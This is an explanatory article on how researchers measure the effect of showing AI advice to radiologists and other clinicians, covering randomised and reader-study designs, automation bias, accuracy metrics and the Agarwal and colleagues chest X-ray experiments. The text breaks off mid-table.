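# Experiments that vary whether radiologists and other clinicians see AI advice

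## What do these experiments vary, and why is a comparison without AI needed?

Many hospitals run software that analyses a medical image or a patient's record and gives the clinician a suggestion, such as a probability of disease or an alarm. The clinician still makes the decision. To measure how much these suggestions change clinicians' decisions, researchers show the AI output for some cases, withhold it for others, and compare the results. Some of these experiments are reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of past cases under controlled conditions and their decisions don't affect patient care. Others are run on hospital wards and in screening programmes. The experiments covered here come from mammography, chest radiography and sepsis alerting.

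A radiologist reads a chest X-ray from a patient with a fever. Beside the image, an AI system's output gives an 80% probability of pneumonia. She sees a hazy patch at the base of the right lung and reports pneumonia. If the patch was obvious, she would have written the same report without the AI, but if it was faint, seeing the AI's output may have persuaded her to report pneumonia. The file looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the AI influenced her.

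### Agreement is not influence

Hospitals can easily count how often radiologists agree with an AI system, but those counts alone don't show that radiologists trust it. A competent radiologist and a competent algorithm will mostly reach the same answer about the same scan with no contact between them, because both answers depend on whether the disease is present. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an AI system used in routine care to flag pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive flags and 97% of its negatives. They rejected 30% of positive flags at first and only 12% by the second year. That drop could reflect growing deference, better flags or a different mix of patients, and agreement rates alone can't separate these explanations.

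Agreement can also be high even if readers ignore the AI, when most answers are "no". In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI system under consideration for deployment. The AI marked 11% of the items as present. The radiologists matched it on about 90% of items, but a reader who marked every finding absent without looking at the screen would have matched it on 89%.

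A courtroom trial shows most clearly why the comparison is needed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a scoring formula that recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it, and in 69.9% of cases when court staff computed it but the judge did not see it. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Without the second group of cases, readers would have credited the formula with a lot of agreement that would have happened anyway.

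### Two potential answers

Some notation makes the problem exact. Write D for the radiologist's decision about one image: 1 if she reports pneumonia, 0 if she doesn't. Ben-Michael and colleagues write D(1) for the decision a person would make with the AI output in view and D(0) for the decision the same person would make on the same case without it. The influence of the AI on this one reading is

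D(1) − D(0).

If both answers are 1, the difference is zero and the AI changed nothing, even if the radiologist agreed with it. The output added a diagnosis if D(1) is 1 and D(0) is 0, and removed one if those values are reversed. Each reading produces only one of the two numbers. The radiologist in the example saw the 80%, so we observe her D(1) but not her D(0). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it also applies to drugs and school programmes.

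Holland described two ways around this problem. One is to assume that the thing under study doesn't change between trials. If you flick a light switch on and off, you can fairly claim to know what the bulb does in both positions, provided that the timing makes no difference and the first flick doesn't affect the second. The equivalent for a radiologist is to read an image without AI and then again with it. The assumption is weaker in her case because she may remember the image from the first reading.

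The other way gives up on the single reading and aims at the average over many. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

E[D(1) − D(0)] = E[D(1)] − E[D(0)],

where E stands for the average over all the readings in question. Nothing on the right-hand side requires both answers from the same reading. Some readings can supply the first average and other readings the second.

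Random assignment makes the comparison between aided and unaided readings fair. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the AI output appears for each of 200 readings, and 100 readings end up in each group. Radiologists report pneumonia in 46 of the aided readings and 38 of the unaided ones. The coin flips are unrelated to how ill the patients are or how cautious the radiologists are, so 38 is an unbiased estimate of how many cases radiologists would have reported in the aided group without AI. This means radiologists don't have to record a judgment before seeing the AI output. The estimated shift, or average effect of showing the AI output, is 8 percentage points. With groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap of 8, so real experiments collect far more readings.

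Researchers can assign cases by case number instead of flipping a coin. In the Dane County trial, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Calculating the output for every case, including those where nobody will see it, matters because it lets researchers sort cases in both groups by the AI's answer and by whether that answer was correct.

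However large the sample, the experiment estimates only the AI's net effect and can't identify which radiologists changed their diagnoses because of it. An increase of 8 percentage points could mean that the AI added 8 diagnoses per hundred readings and removed none, or that it added 20 and removed 12.

### Why not simply ask for an answer first?

An alternative is to have the radiologist record a diagnosis, then show her the AI output and see whether she changes her mind. This yields two answers to the same image. But because people dislike reversing themselves, her second answer may differ from the one she would have given if she had seen the AI output from the start.

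Fogliato and colleagues varied when radiologists saw the AI output. Eleven saw it together with the X-ray, and eight gave a provisional answer first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65% (p = 0.07). The second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers, and only about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The size of the gap between the groups calls for some caution, because the study was small and the researchers balanced the groups by experience without describing random assignment, but these limitations less easily explain why the second group revised so few answers.

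The more recent *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that the effect of answering first may depend on the task and the people. Physicians worked with PULSE, an AI agent for diagnosis. In apparent contrast to the earlier result, those who formed their own view first converged strongly on the agent's answers, while those who had the agent's help from the start varied more. But the first group was five specialists, and the second was three specialists and three residents. The analysis also relies on agreement, in this case how closely final decisions tracked the agent's predictions. Specialists who were often right would agree with an agent that was often right, with or without its help.

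Even if a person's first answer is completely honest, researchers can measure reliance on the AI only when that answer differs from the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the two already match, nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the advice.

Researchers still use the method, sometimes for good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms unaided and then, after a four-week washout (a pause meant to let the reader forget the first reading), read them again with AI. At the second session, the researchers also showed the residents their own earlier answers, so the paper warns against treating the results as independent AI-assisted interpretation. Such a study measures how AI output affects someone who is reconsidering a recorded opinion. This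 suits a clinic where the software serves as a second reader, after the human. A randomised comparison of aided and unaided reads is a better fit for clinics where the output is on the screen from the start.

### What researchers can change

The set of things a clinician sees for a case is the information condition, and researchers can alter it in several ways.

The simplest experiments compare clinicians' accuracy with and without the AI output. The average difference can be near zero even when the output changes clinicians' answers considerably, because moving towards the AI's answer helps when the AI is right and harms when it is wrong. Researchers therefore also calculate how showing the output changes accuracy in the cases the AI got right (the AI-right effect) and in the cases it got wrong (the AI-wrong effect). The AI-wrong effect is relevant to automation bias, the tendency to favour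 an automated suggestion even when it is mistaken. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where people fail to notice that the tool has failed, and errors of commission, where they accept its wrong answer despite evidence to the contrary.

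The unaided comparison also helps separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the images. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least, radiologists who saw the AI output from the start were 96% accurate when the AI was right and 62% accurate when it was wrong, a drop of 34 points. Those who answered before seeing the output, and hardly revised their answers afterwards, went from 94% to 66%. Accuracy therefore fell by 28 points even with almost no AI influence, presumably because images that an algorithm misreads are often hard for people as well. The wrong advice could plausibly account for about 4 points, the gap between 66% and 62%, and even that is uncertain with groups this small.

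Those were the system's real errors. Researchers can also plant errors, which ensures that there are enough to study and that some wrong advice falls on easy images. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 12 of 40 cases carried a deliberately incorrect suggestion. It also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI, so the supposed source varied too. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones a real system makes, and a reader who meets many of them may stop trusting the tool.

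Researchers can also show or hide the clinical history, which includes the referring doctor's notes, the patient's temperature and blood pressure, and laboratory results. The clinician often has this history and the AI often doesn't, partly because someone must check free-text notes by hand for identifying details before developers can use them for training. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which crossed AI output with clinical history in one experiment, illustrates why the history matters. An opaque patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia the likely explanation, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. An algorithm that receives only the image has no information about the cough.

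A radiologist who overrides the AI may therefore be acting on information the AI never received. A reader study that omits the patient's history removes one of her best reasons to disagree with the AI, so its results may not carry over to a clinic where she has that history.

### The three clinical tasks

**Chest radiography.** The radiologist judges which abnormalities an X-ray shows and whether any of them needs treatment or follow-up. The AI typically gives a probability for each abnormality. Agarwal and colleagues used CheXpert, an academic model that covers fourteen common chest abnormalities and was trained on 224,316 images. Clinicians and AI are both scored against a reference answer, called the diagnostic standard. This answer is hard to establish because many chest conditions have no definitive test apart from imaging, and doctors order further tests mostly for patients they already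 suspect have a condition. Researchers therefore often use pooled expert opinion. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities that five chest specialists gave and counted an abnormality as present when the average exceeded 50%. Scores based on such a standard measure closeness to expert consensus, which may differ from the truth.

**Mammography.** The radiologist looks for signs of breast cancer, usually in women without symptoms, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Many radiologists record their judgement as a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram is and what should follow, which runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) for a completed assessment. The AI may suggest a category or a coarser grade, such as low, medium or high suspicion. The diagnostic standard is firmer than in chest radiography because a biopsy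 can confirm a cancer, and later follow-up can show that a woman with a negative result stayed free of one. Follow-up also reveals interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening examination and the next one due.

**Sepsis alerting.** Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Software calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record, not from an image, and sends an alert when the score passes a cut-off. A doctor or nurse then decides whether to examine the patient, take blood cultures, or start antibiotics and fluids. To judge whether an alert was correct, researchers usually check whether the patient later met a formal definition of sepsis. But prompt antibiotics may keep a patient from ever meeting that definition, so an alert that led to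 effective treatment can look like a false alarm. Trials therefore tend to measure outcomes such as deaths or time to treatment. The equivalent of an unaided read is a masked alert, which the system computes and stores but does not show to the treating team.

### Scoring the answers

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when disease is rare. In the dog X-rays, only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a reader who called everything absent would have been 93% accurate. Researchers therefore report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader or the AI correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom they correctly clear.

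Suppose an AI gives these probabilities of pneumonia for ten patients:

| Diagnostic standard | AI probability for each patient |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia (4 patients) | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| No pneumonia (6 patients) | 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

If scores of 0.50 or above count as positive, the AI catches three of the four pneumonias (75% sensitivity) and clears five of the six healthy patients (83% specificity). With a cut-off of 0.30, it catches all four pneumonias (100% sensitivity) but clears only four of the six healthy patients (67% specificity).

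The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the patient with pneumonia has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

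Moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30 didn't change the AUC, because the ranking of the patients stayed the same. Similarly, AI output may make a radiologist more willing to report pneumonia without making her better at telling who has it. This would look like an improvement in a study that reported only her sensitivity.

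## How is the shift caused by AI advice measured?

To measure the shift, researchers need aided and unaided readings that differ only in whether the AI output was on the screen. They can compare different readers, the same reader on different cases, or the same reader on the same cases, either weeks apart or in one sitting. Each design removes some sources of error but introduces others.

### Different readers in each arm

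In the simplest design, researchers randomly split radiologists into two groups, give both groups the same cases and show the AI output to only one. Nobody reads a case twice, so memory of an earlier reading can't affect the result, and nobody in the unaided group has already used the AI. Researchers estimate the shift as the difference between the group averages.

But radiologists differ a lot in skill. Suppose their accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With ten radiologists in each group, differences in skill alone would give the gap between the groups a standard error of about 3.6 points (8 × √(2/10)). A true shift of 4 points would be hard to distinguish from a chance difference in skill between the groups. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 128 radiologists per group, which few research budgets can cover.

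Researchers can balance the groups on readers' known characteristics, but some readers may then drop out. Fogliato and colleagues balanced their two groups by experience and by whether the radiologists had labelled images for AI training, but only 19 of the 24 selected radiologists finished the study. If the five who didn't finish had the least patience for AI, the groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

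### The same reader on different cases

If every radiologist reads some cases with AI and others without, a highly skilled reader raises both averages, so her skill cancels out when they are compared. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) used this design with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays: three with no AI output, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, and six with the diagnosis plus supporting images, such as a map of the regions that had influenced it. The X-rays were assigned to these conditions at random.

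When a physician reads different X-rays with and without AI, her three unaided X-rays may be easier than her aided ones. These differences average out over many physicians, because an X-ray that one person reads unaided goes to somebody else with AI. But three unaided readings are far too few to estimate how much the AI changed any particular physician's readings.

Researchers also vary the order of aided and unaided cases, because if all the unaided cases came first, the effects of practice or tiredness would be mixed up with the effect of the AI. Even then, the advice can influence later unaided readings, a problem called carry-over. A radiologist who has just read fifteen X-rays with AI may keep looking for the kind of faint patch it marked, even when the advice is no longer shown. The measured shift will then probably be too small.

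To check whether earlier conditions affected later ones, researchers can analyse only the first condition that each reader met. Agarwal and colleagues did this for two of the three designs in their project. The AI output moved radiologists' probabilities towards the AI's by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as in the full data, so carry-over doesn't seem to have distorted that estimate. But the standard error rose from 0.003 to 0.013, partly because the analysis used an eighth of the data and partly because it compared different people.

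### The same reader on the same cases, after a washout

Researchers can hold both the reader and the case fixed by having each reader interpret every image twice, once with AI and once without, with a washout period in between. This gives a precise estimate from few readers. It also shows how much each reader's answer changes with AI, which researchers need in order to study how readers weigh the AI's evidence against their own.

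Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 scans of the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read the scans once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI was mdbrain, a commercial product, and on ten of the scans it had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. The researchers found these real errors by searching the records of an outpatient radiology practice. The three least experienced readers rated the wrongly marked arteries as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times.

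Each session included one set of scans with AI and another without. This matters because people's performance can change between sessions. Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read the same sixty patients' scans in four sessions, and the radiologists took about 80 seconds less per patient in the last session than in the first. If every unaided reading had come first, that speedup would have looked like an effect of the AI. The researchers found no such order effect on diagnostic quality.

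Memory can also make the shift look smaller than it is. A reader who remembers the AI's answer may use it in a later unaided reading, and one who remembers her own earlier answer may repeat it. Either would bring her two answers closer together. Agarwal and colleagues tested for carryover of the AI's answers by checking whether AI output from one session affected readers' answers in the next, after washouts of at least two weeks. It didn't, although output in the current session did. This test can't rule out that readers remembered a few distinctive images.

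How the researchers introduce the AI also affects the result. To build trust, Kim and colleagues first showed their readers five correct AI findings. They also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images. A more sceptical introduction might have produced a smaller shift.

### Unaided, then aided, in one sitting

Recording a first answer and then immediately revealing the AI output is the quickest of these designs, because participants don't have to return a month later. But the aided answer always comes after more time with the image. A radiologist who looks again may notice something she missed, with or without AI, so the change in her answer can overstate the AI's influence. Her reluctance to reverse herself has the opposite effect. A control group that reviewed its answers without AI would measure the effect of the second look, but not the effect of the reluctance.

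Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs, and compared showing the AI output from the start with showing it only after the readers had given a first answer. The AI averaged the predictions of eight neural networks and gave a probability for each finding, with a red triangle beside any finding at 60% or more. Any errors in the output were the AI's own, not added by the researchers. The readers' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output from the start and on 89% when they answered first (one-sided p = 0.04).

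Comparing findings just below and just above the cut-off for a red triangle gives a sharper measure. A finding that the AI puts at 58% probably looks much like one it puts at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off (55–59%) and 48% of those just above it (60–65%), a rise of 28 points. In the group that answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%, a rise of 15 points. Some of that group's rise probably reflects real differences between the images on either side of the cut-off, because its members added only 47 flagged findings after seeing the output, or about 4 points when spread over everything the AI flagged. The better measure of the extra influence of seeing the output from the start is therefore the gap between the two rises, about 13 points.

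This extra influence was mostly on less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed no urgent care, 76% of readers' answers agreed with it if they saw the output at once, and 65% if they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is better treated as a hypothesis. The groups hardly differed in overall accuracy (91% and 90%, against 94% for the AI alone) or average time per image (189 and 191 seconds).

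Both groups had AI advice at some point, so the experiment has no arm that worked without it throughout. The second group's first answers come closest, although those readers knew they would get a second opinion. The readers also had no clinical history and only one view of each dog, which limits how far the results apply to human hospitals.

The FDA, the US drug and device regulator, published *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) as guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. It lists factors that may change clinicians' performance, including the number and shape of the marks and whether the output appears during the first reading or after it. A shift measured with one arrangement may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a product that hospitals will use with another.

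### Turning the readings into a number

In this invented example, a radiologist estimates the probability of pneumonia for each of four X-rays, once without AI advice and once with it. The AI is right about patients A and B and wrong about C and D.

| Patient | Diagnostic standard | AI | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | No pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
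| C | No pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| D | Pneumonia | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The **difference in mean reported probability** is the average of the aided column minus the average of the unaided column. Both averages are 0.50, so the difference is zero. This measure would show whether AI leads radiologists to report more disease overall, which affects the number of follow-up tests. It does not detect the AI's influence here because two answers went up and two went down by the same total amount.

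The **change in distance from the AI's answer** measures how much closer the radiologist's answers get to the AI's, whether the AI's are higher or lower. The distance for each patient is the absolute difference between her probability and the AI's. It averages 0.40 unaided and 0.175 aided, so seeing the AI output moved her 0.225 closer to the AI's answers. When both answer only yes or no, the equivalent measure is the change in how often they agree, such as the 5.6-point change in the Dane County bail trial.

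The **change in accuracy** compares her answers with the diagnostic standard instead. If a probability above 0.50 counts as a yes, she was right about all four patients without the AI and only two with it. Her average distance from the standard, counting pneumonia as 1 and its absence as 0, also grew from 0.35 to 0.425. Depending on the measure, the same eight answers show no shift, a large shift towards the AI, or a loss of accuracy. A paper that reports only the first or last of these measures can easily make it seem that clinicians ignored the AI when they didn't.

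An experiment that also varies the clinical history has four information conditions, and a regression can compare all of them at once. Agarwal and colleagues used this one, with the symbols simplified here:

Y = γ₀ + γ_A·A + γ_H·H + γ_AH·A·H + ε

Y is the outcome for one reading, such as whether it was correct. A is 1 if the AI output was shown and 0 if not, H is defined the same way for the history, and ε covers everything else that affects the reading. Suppose radiologists are right on 70% of cases with the image alone, 74% with AI, 75% with the history and 76% with both. Then γ₀ is 70, γ_A is 4 and γ_H is 5. Adding these gives 79%, but accuracy with both is 76%, so the interaction γ_AH is −3.

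The coefficient γ_A is the effect of AI only on radiologists who lack the history (4 points). For radiologists who have the history, the effect is γ_A + γ_AH, or 1 point. The second figure applies to a hospital where radiologists always see the history.

### Why the number of readings can mislead

Readings by the same person or of the same scan are not independent, so a margin of error that treats them as separate pieces of evidence can be too small. Kim and colleagues treated them as separate in their sample-size calculation, which counted 360 readings (9 readers × 20 scans × 2). The 30 pairs of readings behind their result for inexperienced radiologists came from three people and ten scans. If one of the three is unusually suggestible, ten pairs shift together. If one of the AI's false marks looks very much like an aneurysm, it may sway all three readers. The signed-rank test the researchers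 used treats the pairs as independent, so its p-value of 0.002 probably overstates how sure we can be that other inexperienced radiologists would respond in the same way to other false marks.

Multi-reader multi-case analysis is the usual remedy. Several readers interpret the same set of cases, ideally each case both with and without AI, and the analysis separates the variation that comes from readers from the variation that comes from cases. Take the aided answer minus the unaided answer for each reader on each case. These differences vary because the AI affects some readers more than others (variance σ²_R), because it matters more on some cases (σ²_C), and for leftover reasons such as a reader's own inconsistency (σ²_E). With R readers and C cases, the variance of the average shift is

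σ²_R / R + σ²_C / C + σ²_E / (R × C).

With 9 readers, 20 cases and standard deviations of 6, 20 and 45 percentage points, the formula gives 4 + 20 + 11.25 = 35.25. The standard error is the square root of this, about 5.9 points. Treating the 180 differences as independent would give a standard error of about 3.7 points. A measured shift of 10 points would then look convincing (p ≈ 0.01), although it is doubtful under the correct standard error (p ≈ 0.09).

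The formula can also help researchers decide whether to spend money on more readers or more cases. Doubling the readers to 18 would lower the standard error only to 5.3 points, because the middle term would stay at 20. Doubling the cases to 40 would lower it to 4.4 points.

The same approach works for the AUC, but a single reading has no AUC, so the analysis calculates one for each reader in each condition. It also estimates how correlated these AUCs are as a result of being calculated from the same cases.

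Earlier experiments often accounted for variation among readers but largely ignored variation among images. Fogliato and colleagues calculated their standard errors by repeatedly resampling the readers, and Solomon and colleagues included a term for each physician in their statistical model. These two experiments used only 40 and 24 images, respectively. In the 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues allowed for correlated errors both within each radiologist and within each patient.

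### Why researchers may split cases by whether the AI was right

Researchers can report the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice separately if the software analyses every case before anyone reads it. Whether the AI is right about an X-ray depends on its output and the diagnostic standard, and showing the output to a radiologist changes neither. Correctness is therefore a fixed fact about the case, like the patient's age, so sorting cases by it afterwards doesn't ruin the randomised experiment, as other kinds of sorting can. Among the cases that the AI got wrong, chance still decided which readings were aided, and the comparison remains fair. Masked alerts, which are generated but hidden from clinicians, make the same split possible in sepsis research.

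Sorting cases by something that happens during the reading can bias the comparison between aided and unaided radiologists. For example, researchers might look only at cases where the radiologist disagreed with the AI. Many aided radiologists with weak objections will have accepted the AI's advice, so the aided group keeps mostly cases where the radiologist had strong evidence against the AI. The unaided group still includes cases with weak objections. The two sets of cases no longer match, and the aided radiologists will look better than they are.

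The diagnostic standard must also be independent of what radiologists saw. In a reader study it usually is, because researchers establish it separately. In patient care, doctors order a biopsy when they suspect cancer, so showing AI output may affect which cancers they confirm and therefore which AI answers count as right.

Even with a fair split, the effects of correct and wrong advice are difficult to compare, because the images that an AI gets wrong are often harder to read. If wrong advice moves readers more than correct advice does, they may have been less sure about those images to begin with. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting errors, so that some readers see correct advice on an image and others see incorrect advice on the same image.

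### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, one group of radiologists reads 100 cases without AI, and a comparable group reads the same cases with the AI's output visible. The AI is right on 80 cases and wrong on 20.

| Cases | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Effect of showing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (80) | 75% | 85% | +10 points |
| AI wrong (20) | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| All (100) | 72% | 76% | +4 points |

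The last row weights the other two by their share of cases: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The AI output helps on balance because it is right four times as often as it is wrong, even though a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

If correct advice adds 10 points to readers' accuracy and wrong advice subtracts 20, the net effect is 10q − 20(1 − q), where q is the share of cases the AI gets right. This is above zero only when q is greater than two thirds. In general, if correct advice adds g points and wrong advice subtracts h, the AI's break-even accuracy is h / (g + h). The calculation assumes that g and h stay the same as q changes, which is doubtful because readers who keep catching an AI in errors will probably trust it less. It also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Researchers who don't want to assume that can do the calculation separately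 for patients with and without the disease.

If the experiment had no unaided arm, the researchers would see 85% accuracy when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong. They might overestimate the effect of following the AI by attributing the whole 45-point gap to it. Fifteen points of the gap were there without any AI (75% against 60%), because the AI's errors fell on harder cases. Showing the output accounts for the other 30 points, with accuracy rising 10 points on the cases the AI got right and falling 20 points on the cases it got wrong.

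Solomon and colleagues' results show how much a comparison without AI can matter. Their AI was a neural network published with a public collection of chest X-rays. Its errors were real, but the researchers chose the images so that it was wrong on a third of them. Physicians who saw only the AI's diagnosis were right 64% of the time when it was right and 27% when it was wrong, a gap of 37 points. Without AI, accuracy on the same two groups of images was 45% and 24%, so 21 of the 37 points were not caused by seeing the AI's diagnosis.

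The AI-right effect was therefore about +19 points and the AI-wrong effect about +3. Solomon and colleagues took the large difference in accuracy between the two groups of images as a sign that physicians trust AI too much. The unaided readings give little support for this, and the size of the difference did not vary significantly between the aided and unaided conditions. But the results don't show that wrong advice is harmless either. The two percentages used to calculate the +3 each have a standard error of 7 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of ten points or more. The physicians were also right only 24% of the time unaided, on a question with 14 possible answers, so their accuracy could not have fallen much further.

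### Which decisions changed?

Averages show only the net effect, so the worked example can't establish how many decisions the AI changed, but it does set limits. Assume each case has one reading. On the 80 cases where the AI was right, correct answers rose from 60 to 68, so at least 8 decisions changed. As many as 32 could have changed if some radiologists moved away from the AI's correct advice. On the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, correct answers fell from 12 to 8, so between 4 and 20 decisions changed. Overall, a net gain of 4 correct answers per 100 cases could result from anywhere between 12 and 52 changed decisions.

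If researchers assume that the output never pushes anyone away from the AI's answer, this range narrows to exactly 12. The assumption is reasonable for most readers, but the averages can't confirm it, and it might well be false for a radiologist who has learned to distrust a particular system.

When each reader reads a case twice, once with AI advice and once without, the experiment can compare aided and unaided answers to the same image. The two answers may differ because of the AI, or because radiologists sometimes contradict themselves on a second reading even when nothing about the display has changed. Measuring this inconsistency would require a group that read the same cases twice without AI. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, like most, had no such group.

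## What happened when radiologists were given AI predictions, patient history or both?

Agarwal and colleagues used three of these designs in one project on chest X-rays. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved towards them but didn't become more accurate on average. The history seemed to help a little, but its value is uncertain because of how the researchers scored the answers.

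Agarwal and colleagues first circulated their paper in July 2023 and have revised it since. The figures below come from the August 2026 version, so they may differ from figures quoted elsewhere.

### The radiologists, the cases and the AI

The project involved 227 radiologists. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which supply hospitals with radiologists who read images remotely. Only about 14% were based in the United States, but all routinely diagnosed US patients, and about 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. The researchers paid the companies $7.50 to $13 per patient, and the companies paid the radiologists by the case. The other 33 radiologists worked for VinMec, a healthcare system in Vietnam, and were not paid for taking part.

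The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system, none of whom had an earlier X-ray for comparison. The clinical histories varied a lot in detail. One doctor had written only "trauma", while another described the patient's symptoms and listed the conditions the doctor was worried about.

The AI was the 2019 model CheXpert. Its errors were real, and none of the 324 cases were in its training data. Before starting, the radiologists read about how CheXpert had performed against radiologists in earlier research, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and learned that it had no access to the patient history. They also had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice, so outright distrust does not explain the results well.

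The radiologists used a slider to give the probability that each possible abnormality was present. Unless they had ruled an abnormality out, they also decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (one involving the heart or the central part of the chest). Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience, set the diagnostic standard by assessing every patient from the X-ray and the history.

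### Three designs

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Readings per patient | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 1 | A different set of 15 patients in each information condition, with the conditions in random order |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | 4 | Every patient in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | 2 | All patients without AI, then all again with it; history for half of them |

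In Design 1, no radiologist assessed the same patient both with and without AI. In Design 2, radiologists did, but the comparison relies on the washout. Design 3 doesn't rely on a washout, because radiologists gave their unaided answer before they saw the AI's prediction, but every aided reading was therefore also a second look at the X-ray.

### The average results

When radiologists saw only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from the AI's by an average of 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap was 18.3% smaller when they also saw the AI's predictions, so they didn't ignore them. Seeing the patient's history did not significantly change the gap.

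Moving towards the AI's predictions didn't bring the radiologists closer to the diagnostic standard. Their average distance from the standard was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and adding AI predictions increased it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. The 95% confidence interval for the change, about −0.005 to +0.011, is compatible with an improvement of at most about 2%.

Adding the patient history instead of the AI prediction reduced the distance by 0.009, or 4.0% (p < 0.05). The interaction between AI and history was close to zero (0.001, with a standard error of 0.005), so radiologists showed no sign of using the AI better when they knew more about the patient. The AI added about 6 seconds to a reading that otherwise took 154 seconds.

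This is puzzling because the AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have matched the standard better by copying its answers. Statistically combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's own gave an AUC of 0.88. However, the AI's advantage varied widely by condition. It outperformed 89% of the radiologists at detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), but only 42% at detecting oedema (fluid in the lungs) and 43% at detecting pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

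### How gains and losses cancelled out

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by the AI's predicted probability of an abnormality and found that the average effect of roughly zero combined helpful and harmful effects. Seeing a probability below 20% brought radiologists closer to the standard, but seeing one between about 20% and 60% moved them further from it and made their follow-up decisions worse. Too few cases had high predictions to show clearly what effect those had.

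Middling AI predictions can do harm because most patients didn't have the abnormality in question. The standard counted the two main findings as present in only about 15% of assessments, so a radiologist who would have said 10% and moves up towards an AI prediction of 35% is usually moving away from the right answer. When the prediction was in this range, radiologists reported higher probabilities with AI than without it.

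The two effects can cancel, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose 100 patients don't have the abnormality. The AI predicts a 5% chance of it for 60 of them and a 35% chance for the other 40.

| Patients | AI | Unaided | Aided | Change in distance from the AI | Change in distance from the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.245 | −0.045 | +0.045 |

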